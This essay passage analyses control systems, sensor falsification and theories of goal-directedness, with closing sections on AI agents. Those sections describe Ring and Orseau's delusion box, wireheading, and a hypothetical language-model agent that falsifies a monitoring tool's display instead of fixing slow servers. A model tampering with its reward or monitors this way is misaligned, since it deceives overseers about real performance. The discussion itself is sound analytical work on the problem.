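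Like the proportional heater, Watt's governor leaves part of the error uncorrected, as *On Uniform Rotation* explains. According to the Clerk Maxwell Foundation, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell called devices "moderators" if their correction is proportional to the speed error, and "governors" if they also respond to the error's integral. Watt's device is a moderator by this definition, but a false reading changes how both kinds of device behave.

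In *On Governors*, Maxwell also mentions machines in which a spinning piece presses harder against a surface as the speed rises. The friction slows the machine, so the same part responds to speed and acts as the brake. An experimenter who presses the piece against the surface by hand is pushing the system by braking it directly. Making the piece heavier changes the braking force at every speed, much as tilting a bowl changes its slope. Neither intervention falsifies a reading, so this device is closer to a fan slowed by air resistance than to Watt's governor.

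A float valve is easier to classify. Mayr traces it to a water clock that Ktesibios built in Alexandria in the third century BC. Water ran through a small vessel into the clock's main tank. A float in the vessel rose with the water and narrowed the inlet, which kept the water level constant. If someone put a small weight on the float so that it sat a centimetre deeper, the inlet would not narrow until the water had risen further. The level would settle about a centimetre higher, and the clock would run fast.

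The weighted float also displaces a little more water, which raises the level slightly. As a sham, the experimenter could lower an object that displaces the same extra volume into the vessel without touching the float. The level would rise briefly and then return to where it was.

A bimetal strip is made of two bonded metals that expand by different amounts, so it bends as it warms. In a simple thermostat, the bending breaks an electrical contact and turns off the heater. Bonnemain's 1783 thermostat worked on a similar principle, with an iron rod inside a lead tube. The tube's expansion moved an air damper on a furnace, and a dial set the temperature.

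Warming the strip with a lamp falsifies its reading of the room's temperature. But if the strip carries the heating current itself and the variable of interest is the strip's own temperature, the lamp is a push, because it changes that variable directly. The experimenter can still falsify the reading by bending the strip with a fingertip until the contact opens, which makes the strip cool although it was never too hot. The strip's bend counts as a reading of temperature in both cases because it can be inaccurate.

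A chemical buffer has no such part. It is a solution of a weak acid and its partner base that resists changes in acidity. Its pH, a scale on which lower numbers mean more acid, follows

pH = pKa + log₁₀([base]/[acid])

where pKa is a constant for the acid, about 4.76 for acetic acid. A litre containing 0.1 moles each of acetic acid and acetate has a pH of 4.76. Adding 0.01 moles of strong acid converts some of the acetate, leaving 0.09 moles of base and 0.11 of acid, and lowers the pH only to about 4.67. In a litre of pure water, the same addition would lower it from 7 to 2.

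Doubling the acetate changes the buffer's chemical balance itself and raises the pH by about 0.3. The ratio of base to acid could therefore be mistaken for the buffer's reading, but a controller would bring its reading back near the old value, and here the ratio stays doubled.

A chemical buffer can hold a solution at a steady pH without sensing it, and a machine with a pH electrode and a pump could hold the solution at the same pH by sensing it. If the machine's electrode read 0.5 too high, the solution would settle at a pH about 0.5 too low. Putting an electrode with the same error in the buffered solution would not change the pH.

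### Boundaries and graded results

People can accept the same measurements and still disagree about how to describe the system. An engine and its governor can be described as one machine with two changing quantities, the engine's speed and the height of the governor's weights. On this description, both quantities settle through mechanical forces, and the new pulley changes those forces. Someone who treats the engine and the governor as separate will call the height of the weights a reading of the engine's speed, but will predict the same new speed.

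Marken draws the boundary of a living control system around the nervous system, so an animal's muscles are part of its environment. The springiness that returned the deafferented monkeys' arms to the target is then a passive property of the environment, but if the boundary is drawn at the skin, it is part of how the monkey holds its arm in place. Cutting the sensory nerves shows whether the return needs sensation, but not where the monkey's control system ends.

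An experimenter should state the boundary used to separate control from passive convergence and report what fraction of the offset the variable followed, instead of only calling the system a controller or passive. Powers saw little point in a controller with a loop gain of 0.5, but a reader with a different threshold can still use the reported fraction.

A report on the room with two thermometers might state that a two-degree offset on the north thermometer lowered the room's temperature by 0.9 degrees within half an hour, that a sham lamp had no effect, and that the room returned to its old temperature afterwards without overshooting. If the measurement was accurate to 0.1 degrees, the temperature changed by between 40 and 50 per cent of the offset. The report should add that nobody falsified the south thermometer, since offsetting both would have doubled the change.

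## What a shifted resting value shows about goals

How far a variable follows a false sensor reading shows how much of its stability depends on the sensor. Whether the system also has a goal depends on what a goal is, and philosophers and biologists disagree about that.

### The equilibrium problem

Nagel and others tried to define goal-directed systems by their persistence and plasticity, but marbles in bowls and damped pendulums also have these properties. Bedau uses the term *equilibrium problem* for the search for a further condition that excludes such systems.

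One way to avoid the problem is to accept that marbles and pendulums have goals. Nagel rejected this because nearly every process that restores an equilibrium would then count as goal-directed, and the term would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds that we would attribute the wrong goals to faulty systems. For example, a thermostat whose sensor reads three degrees too high brings a room to 17 °C and keeps it there when the dial is set to 20 °C. Judging by persistence and plasticity alone, we would have to conclude that its goal was 17 °C.

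Another proposal is that a system has a goal only if people care where it ends up. Bedau objects that there are undoubtedly undiscovered forms of life, some of which people may never know about, and that these have goals too. Caring about a marble also doesn't give it a goal.

Nagel's own solution was to require that the variables governing a goal-directed system be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one can occur with any value of the others. Bedau tries several interpretations of this condition on more complicated pendulums. If the system only needs two independent variables, a bob on a rubber band qualifies as goal-directed, because gravity and the air temperature (which changes the band's length) both affect it. If the system needs two independent restoring forces, a steel bob swinging above a magnet qualifies. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated would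 exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude the regulation of water in the blood, since the kidneys and muscles each respond only to the blood's water content.

Nagel could instead require the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring forces. This excludes the pendulums, but also working controllers, because their corrections match the disturbances. He therefore revised the condition to require independence except for the balance that the system itself brings about.

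### The unhitched governor and the shattered bowl

Nagel used the Watt governor to explain the revised condition. If the governor is not connected to the steam engine, its arms can take any spread at any engine speed, because no law of nature links the two. The balance between disturbance and correction exists only because someone has connected the parts in a particular way.

Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble. If someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides, nothing balances a push on the marble. The balance depended on how the system was put together, as it did in the engine, so the revised condition does not exclude the marble.

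Sensor falsification offers a way around this reply, because part of the loop still works after the break and responds to whatever value it is given. Suppose someone removes the belt that spins the governor's arms but leaves the linkage from the arms to the steam valve. The arms no longer follow the engine's speed. But if the person lifts them by hand, the valve closes and the engine slows, as it would if the engine had been running too fast.

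The shattered bowl has no such half. The force on the marble depended directly on the marble's position, with no signal in between that could carry a different value. Slicing off the sides removes that force, and no remaining part would push the marble if someone supplied a false position. Breaking either system ends the balance, but only the governor can still be operated afterwards by supplying a substitute for the missing measurement.

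However, a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open shows that this criterion is too loose. The depth of the water sets the pressure at the drain, and the pressure drives the outflow. Suppose someone seals a lid over the tub and pumps in air until it adds as much pressure as ten centimetres of water, while the tap keeps running at the same rate. Water runs out faster until the depth has fallen by ten centimetres. The pressure no longer matches the depth, and the depth shifts by the whole offset, just as it would under integral control.

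The difference is in where the energy comes from. The compressed air itself drives the extra water out, so it is better classed as a push. When a hand lifts the governor's arms, the valve reduces the steam, and the engine's load, not the hand, slows the engine. A lamp beside a thermostat gives out heat, yet the room gets colder. To solve the equilibrium problem, the test therefore needs a rule that the falsification must not itself do the work of moving the variable. Without this rule, the bathtub would count as a controller of its depth.

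### More elaborate pendulums

Bedau also considers the proposal that goal-directed behavior requires a causal connection between disturbance and correction that is not simple and direct. He responds by imagining an absurd pendulum. A steel bob hangs on a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet, and this pendulum hangs from the bob of another one. The apparatus is in a chamber without gravity. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the chamber's temperature, which changes the length of the rubber band. The causes are complex and remote, but the pendulum is no more goal-directed than a simple one.

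Sensor falsification leads to the same conclusion, but only if the experimenter does both halves of the test. Suppose a camera on the bridge counts the vehicles. A false count would change the chamber's temperature and therefore the bob's resting height, so the bob follows a false reading. But the bob has no effect on the traffic, and if the experimenter holds the count fixed and pushes the bob, the magnet returns it exactly as before. The pendulum combines a passive attractor with a one-way response, like a marble in a bowl on top of a motorized blind.

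A much simpler pendulum would pass. If a camera films the bob, and a computer adjusts two magnets to keep the bob's image in the centre of the frame, then shifting the image moves the bob. So a system does not have to be complex to meet this criterion, whereas Bedau complained that the conditions he rejected rewarded complexity.

### Value as the missing ingredient

Bedau would still ask what good the camera and magnets do. On his own account, equilibrium systems lack goals when their settling is of no value to anything. A woodpecker benefits from finding grubs, and the people who use a steam engine benefit from its governor, but a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl need not benefit anyone. He counts something as a benefit if it promotes the interests of a thing that can be better or worse off. Water benefits a plant in this sense. A steady supply of water also keeps the whirlpool above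 a bathtub drain going, but it doesn't benefit the whirlpool, which has no interests.

In his best argument, Bedau imagines a creature with a marble and bowl inside its body as an organ of balance. The creature stays upright as long as the marble stays at the bottom of the bowl. The marble obeys the same mechanics as any other, yet it now has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. Bedau concludes that mechanics cannot be what distinguishes this system from an ordinary marble in a bowl.

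The test suggests another explanation of this case. If someone holds a magnet beside the creature and draws the marble to the left, the creature should lean to compensate for a tilt that isn't there. The marble still doesn't control its own position, but the creature now uses that position to sense its tilt. Bedau foresees the objection that the larger system is responsible, and answers that a complex solar system could contain a simple equilibrium system without having any goal. This shows that complexity is not enough to explain the goal, but it doesn't rule out control as the explanation, because a solar system is not a controller.

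To separate value from control, we need a controller that benefits nobody. Suppose the pendulum with the camera came about by accident and runs in an empty building. It would follow a shifted image just as well as a pendulum that somebody needed. If Bedau is right, it has no goal, and no measurement of its resting value could show that. He adds in a note that the system needn't actually benefit anyone, since it can be enough that an appropriate person believed or intended it to be valuable. The thermostat in the chronically cold office can therefore have a goal, even though it did the occupant no good.

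Value can also exist without control. The Antarctic icefish presumably benefits from its steady temperature, but the sea keeps it steady. This is consistent with Bedau's view, since he claims only that value is necessary for a goal, not sufficient, but it means that his diagnosis cannot replace the test.

### Purpose as the control of perception

In perceptual control theory, having a purpose means controlling a perception, so even the accidental pendulum has one. The reference value is what the system intends to perceive. If a false reading moves the resting value, and the system also resists disturbances, the theory treats the shift as direct evidence of a purpose.

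The theory handles the standard objections to behavioural definitions well. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, lists three things that such definitions have failed to do together: exclude the marble, pick out one goal among the many states a process leads to, and allow for goals that a system never reaches. His example of an unreached goal is a salmon returning to the stream where it hatched, which has since dried up and so cannot be guiding the fish through feedback.

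Perceptual control theory answers each of these. The marble has no perception to control. Falsifying different readings shows which of them the system corrects, as with the three cursors. The other effects of its actions are by-products. The salmon's reference value, perhaps for a particular smell, exists in the fish now, whether or not any water still has that smell. The fish keeps swimming because its perception does not match that value.

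Okasha thinks that behaviour leaves the goal too uncertain, and that a definition of goal-directedness should appeal directly to what is inside the system. He thinks the most promising feature common to goal-directed processes is an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the goal and helps to cause the process. If these processes turn out not to share such a feature, he would conclude that people project goals onto nature. Psychologists have found that humans tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none.

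A shifted resting value is weaker evidence for an inner representation than for control. The heater and fan with separate switches followed false readings although neither contained a target temperature for the room, and beta cells bring blood glucose to a steady level without necessarily storing a number for that level. If a switch's threshold counted as representing the temperature at which it acts, almost any controller would contain a representation, and Okasha's requirement would add little to the perceptual control theorist's.

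### Markers, mistakes and mimicry

A controller with a false reading makes a mistake, which a marble cannot do. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) base their account of goals on this difference. They argue that goal-directed actions have to meet standards, which an action can fail by coming too early or too late, being too weak or too strong, or being aimed at the wrong thing. An action starts or stops in response to a *marker*, a physical sign of the thing that calls for it.

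Blood clotting is their main example. When a blood vessel is cut, small cell fragments called platelets have to start a clot quickly. They have a receptor for a sequence of three amino acids that repeats along collagen, a large protein in the vessel wall, but none for injuries themselves. An injury exposes the collagen, the receptor binds the sequence, and clotting begins. The sequence is much easier to detect than an injury because it is always the same, while injuries vary endlessly.

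The drawback is that platelets respond to the sequence even without an injury. A fatty plaque in an artery can also expose it, and the resulting clot may block the artery. Hill and colleagues point out that such mistakes are possible only because the marker and the injury differ. Mimicry is possible for the same reason. A Venus flytrap smells like food and catches the flies that come for it, and the chicks of parasitic birds get fed because they sound like the host's own young.

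Feeding shows how a marker can stop an action. The goal is to supply the body's tissues with nutrients, but food often takes several hours to reach them. An animal that ate until its tissues had enough would eat far too much, so the brain relies on earlier signs, including hormones and the stretching of the stomach. We expect that inflating a balloon in an animal's stomach would make it stop eating while its tissues still lacked food.

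In this account, an experimenter who falsifies a reading is producing a mistake on purpose. But a marker differs slightly from a reading, because the amino-acid sequence is outside the platelet, whereas a reading is the signal that the system forms in response. A marker also doesn't have to be part of a feedback loop. Hill and colleagues think it unlikely that feedback about success ends clotting, though they do not rule it out. If they are right, clotting resembles the motorized blind more than the thermostat. They would still call it goal-directed, so for them, failing to find a loop would not show that a process lacks a goal.

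Calling something a mistake also requires already knowing the goal. In autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body's own cells. Matthen and Levy used this case against Nagel's definition, which seemed to imply that the immune system's goal was then to destroy the body. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy infectious agents, and that the attack is misdirected because the markers on the body's cells are indistinguishable from those on the infectious agents. That is plausible, but it relies on knowing what immune systems are good for. An experimenter who only saw the immune system respond to a marker could not tell which responses were mistakes.

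### Direction from an external field

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, draw the line differently and count systems like the marble as goal-directed. In their *field theory*, a goal-directed thing moves within a larger physical structure, a field, that guides it from wherever it starts and after most disturbances. The field may be a chemical gradient, the sound around a ship or the pull of gravity. Persistence and plasticity are signs of this guidance, not its definition. A ball in a funnel counts as goal-directed to some degree because it can stray from its path and return, while a ball in a tight-fitting tube does not count because it cannot stray.

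They hold that the direction always comes from outside. A bacterium swims in straight runs separated by random tumbles, and it moves towards food because its runs last longer when they happen to go the right way. It needs machinery to detect the food and to swim, but nothing inside it contains the information about where the food is. Without a food gradient, the same machinery would not take it in any particular direction.

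If a system's direction comes from the field, then a false field guides it in the same way as any other. A homing torpedo that turns towards a decoy is following the decoy's sound just as it followed the ship's, and the hatchling turtles in an artificial magnetic field were responding correctly to the field they were in. Falsifying a sensor would still show which fields guide a system, but the system's response would not count as an error.

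This has the advantage of explaining marbles, bacteria and torpedoes in the same way, but it hides a difference between them. To send the ball in the funnel somewhere else, someone has to tilt or move the funnel, which changes the forces on the ball. The decoy's sound exerts almost no force on the torpedo, which turns using its own motor and rudder.

Hill and colleagues object with a case in which the field stays the same and the behaviour changes. The worm *C. elegans* eats bacteria, but some bacteria that infect it smell like food. Worms approach these at first, but learn to avoid the smell after a bad experience. The bacteria and their smell have not changed, so the worm's response to the marker must have.

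An experimenter could press the objection further by altering the signal in the wire between the torpedo's microphone and its rudder. The torpedo would turn even though the sound in the water had not changed. Babcock and McShea could reply that the signal is external to the rudder, since they say that "external" is a relative term and that organisms contain fields that guide their smaller parts. But if the wiring inside a torpedo can be an external source of direction, the claim that direction is always external no longer distinguishes the ship's sound from the torpedo's own machinery.

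### Changing what an action does

All of these tests change what reaches the system. Another kind of test leaves the reading alone and changes what the system's actions do. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can stop the water very well, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

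Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it heads left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice changes so that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four. Heading right now gives it a chance of only 0.30, and heading left gives it 0.70. A mouse that has learned about the new ice, for instance over many trials, should head left although the cheese is still usually on the right. If it does, it was heading right because of where that took it.

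A thermostat fails this test. If it is set to 20 °C in a room at 19 °C and someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it will call for heat, the room will get colder, and it will keep calling for heat. The temperature moves further from the set point, just as it did when the reading was reversed. Yet the same thermostat follows a sensor offset almost perfectly, so passing the sensor test does not make something an agent in this sense.

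Kenton and colleagues add that the answer changes if we include the people who made the thermostat. If its makers had known that the device would cool the room, they would have designed it differently, so the thermostat and its creation process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat trained networks the same way. A network trained to steer a mouse through mazes is fixed once training ends. If "left" began to move the mouse right, the network would presumably still choose "left" when the cheese was on the left. Training it in the altered maze would produce a different policy, so the agent is the training process and generally not the finished network.

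A person can easily meet their criterion. After a few wobbles, Powers's participant took control of a cursor that moved the opposite way to the handle. Researchers who study animal behaviour have a similar standard. Okasha describes Dickinson's two criteria for telling goal-directed actions from habits. A rat that presses a lever for food should stop once it no longer values the food, and it should be able to learn that a different action now produces the food. Okasha finds the second criterion too strict, because an animal might act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to work out what causes what.

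That objection applies only in part to Kenton and colleagues, since they are defining agents, not desires, but it does show what their criterion adds. An offset shows which variable a finished system is correcting, which is what someone needs to know to predict where the maze network will take the mouse. Changing the effects of the system's actions shows whether the system, or whatever made it, chose those corrections for their results. That second experiment is needed to predict how further training would change the network.

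### The reading or the thing read

With a lamp beside its sensor, the thermostat holds the room at 17 °C and its reading at 20 °C. It has succeeded if its goal was a reading of 20 °C, but not if its goal was a room at 20 °C.

Philosophers of mind face the same choice when they try to explain how mental states can be about things, the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. When someone sees a snake, light from the snake forms a pattern on the retina, and that pattern causes the mental state. The *problem of distal content* is to explain why the state is about the snake and not the pattern, which is a closer cause.

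Falsifying a reading cannot by itself settle which goal a system has. Hill and colleagues recount experiments by Ewert in which toads approached a rectangle that moved along its longer axis, as a worm does, although there was no food nearby. A toad would do this whether its goal was to reach worms or to reach long things that move lengthways, because either way it would have to find its target through the same eyes.

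One response is to look at what makes the behaviour useful. Hill and colleagues follow the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who holds that a representation is useful because it corresponds to what it represents. Approaching such shapes is useful to a toad because they are often food, so the shapes are markers for food. This answer needs evidence from outside the laboratory, where such shapes usually are food.

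It can also be hard to find out which benefit matters. Okasha discusses an example from Larry Wright, in which freshwater plankton move up and down during the day. Experiments with artificial light showed that they were keeping the light around them roughly constant. Wright thought the benefit was a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha accepts that light is the main cue but thinks the benefit is more likely avoiding predators. The experiments identified what the plankton respond to, but had no bearing on this disagreement.

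Another response looks at how the system forms its reading. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* discusses Schulte's proposal that a perception is about a distant object only if a *constancy mechanism* produces it. Such a mechanism keeps the perception steady while the sensory input varies, so a person walking towards us does not seem to grow. The thermostat that uses the middle value of three thermometers does something similar. A lamp beside any one of them has no effect, so it would be odd to say that the thermostat's goal concerns that thermometer's reading rather than the temperature of the room, which all three measure.

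The paper objects that the core of Schulte's proposal is a narrower version of an earlier one by Fred Dretske, and that Schulte gives no reason for narrowing it. Extra sensors also have limits. Placing lamps beside two of the three thermometers still changes the temperature at which the room settles. However many sensors a controller has, it must combine their readings into some signal before it acts, and a false value of that signal will misdirect it.

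#### An agent that can deceive itself

A thermostat has no way to put a lamp beside its own sensor. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider agents that can do the equivalent. Everything the agent observes first passes through a *delusion box*, which applies

o = d(oᵉ)

where oᵉ is the observation that the environment supplies, o is the one that reaches the agent, and d is a program that the agent chooses. At the start, d changes nothing. The agents are idealized ones with unlimited computing power, and the results are arguments about what they would do, not experiments.

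An agent that maximizes reward receives the reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to show the maximum, 1, for ever. Suppose it believes with probability P that the box exists, and that it would otherwise earn an average reward of r. Using the box is worth more than P. Not using it is worth less than P·r + (1 − P), because the agent can earn at most 1 even if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time that

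P > 1/(2 − r)

With an average reward of 0.5, it needs to be just over two-thirds sure.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would also use the box. One has a goal defined in terms of its observations, and can program the box to display whatever sequence counts as success. The other tries to predict its observations, and can use the box to make them perfectly predictable. Both have to replace the environment's output and so can no longer observe the environment, while the reward-maximizing agent can falsify the reward and leave its other inputs accurate. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment avoids constant use of the box, because the box would prevent it from gaining that knowledge.

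The first three agents have goals that concern the reading. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* describes an alternative in which the agent's values are defined in terms of its model of the environment instead of its observations. (*Wireheading* means taking control of one's own reward signal.) If such an agent wants a room at 20 °C, it can work out that the box would change the display and leave the room cold. But the agent needs an accurate model, and the paper's example of an inaccurate one is that of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

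An ordinary sensor offset would not show whether an agent's goal is the reading or the quantity being measured. If a monitoring tool read 50 milliseconds too high, and the language-model agent that manages a website's servers did not know, the agent would bring the true response time to about 150 milliseconds instead of 200 with either goal.

The two goals lead to different behaviour once the agent knows how the tool works and can change its settings. When a surge of visitors slows the site, an agent whose goal is the reading could make the tool display 200 instead of adding servers. An agent whose goal is the response time would gain nothing by changing the display. If a second tool revealed the 50-millisecond error, this agent would correct the first tool's setting and bring the true time back to 200. An agent that left the setting alone in both situations would be harder to interpret,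 because it may have been trained not to touch monitoring tools.
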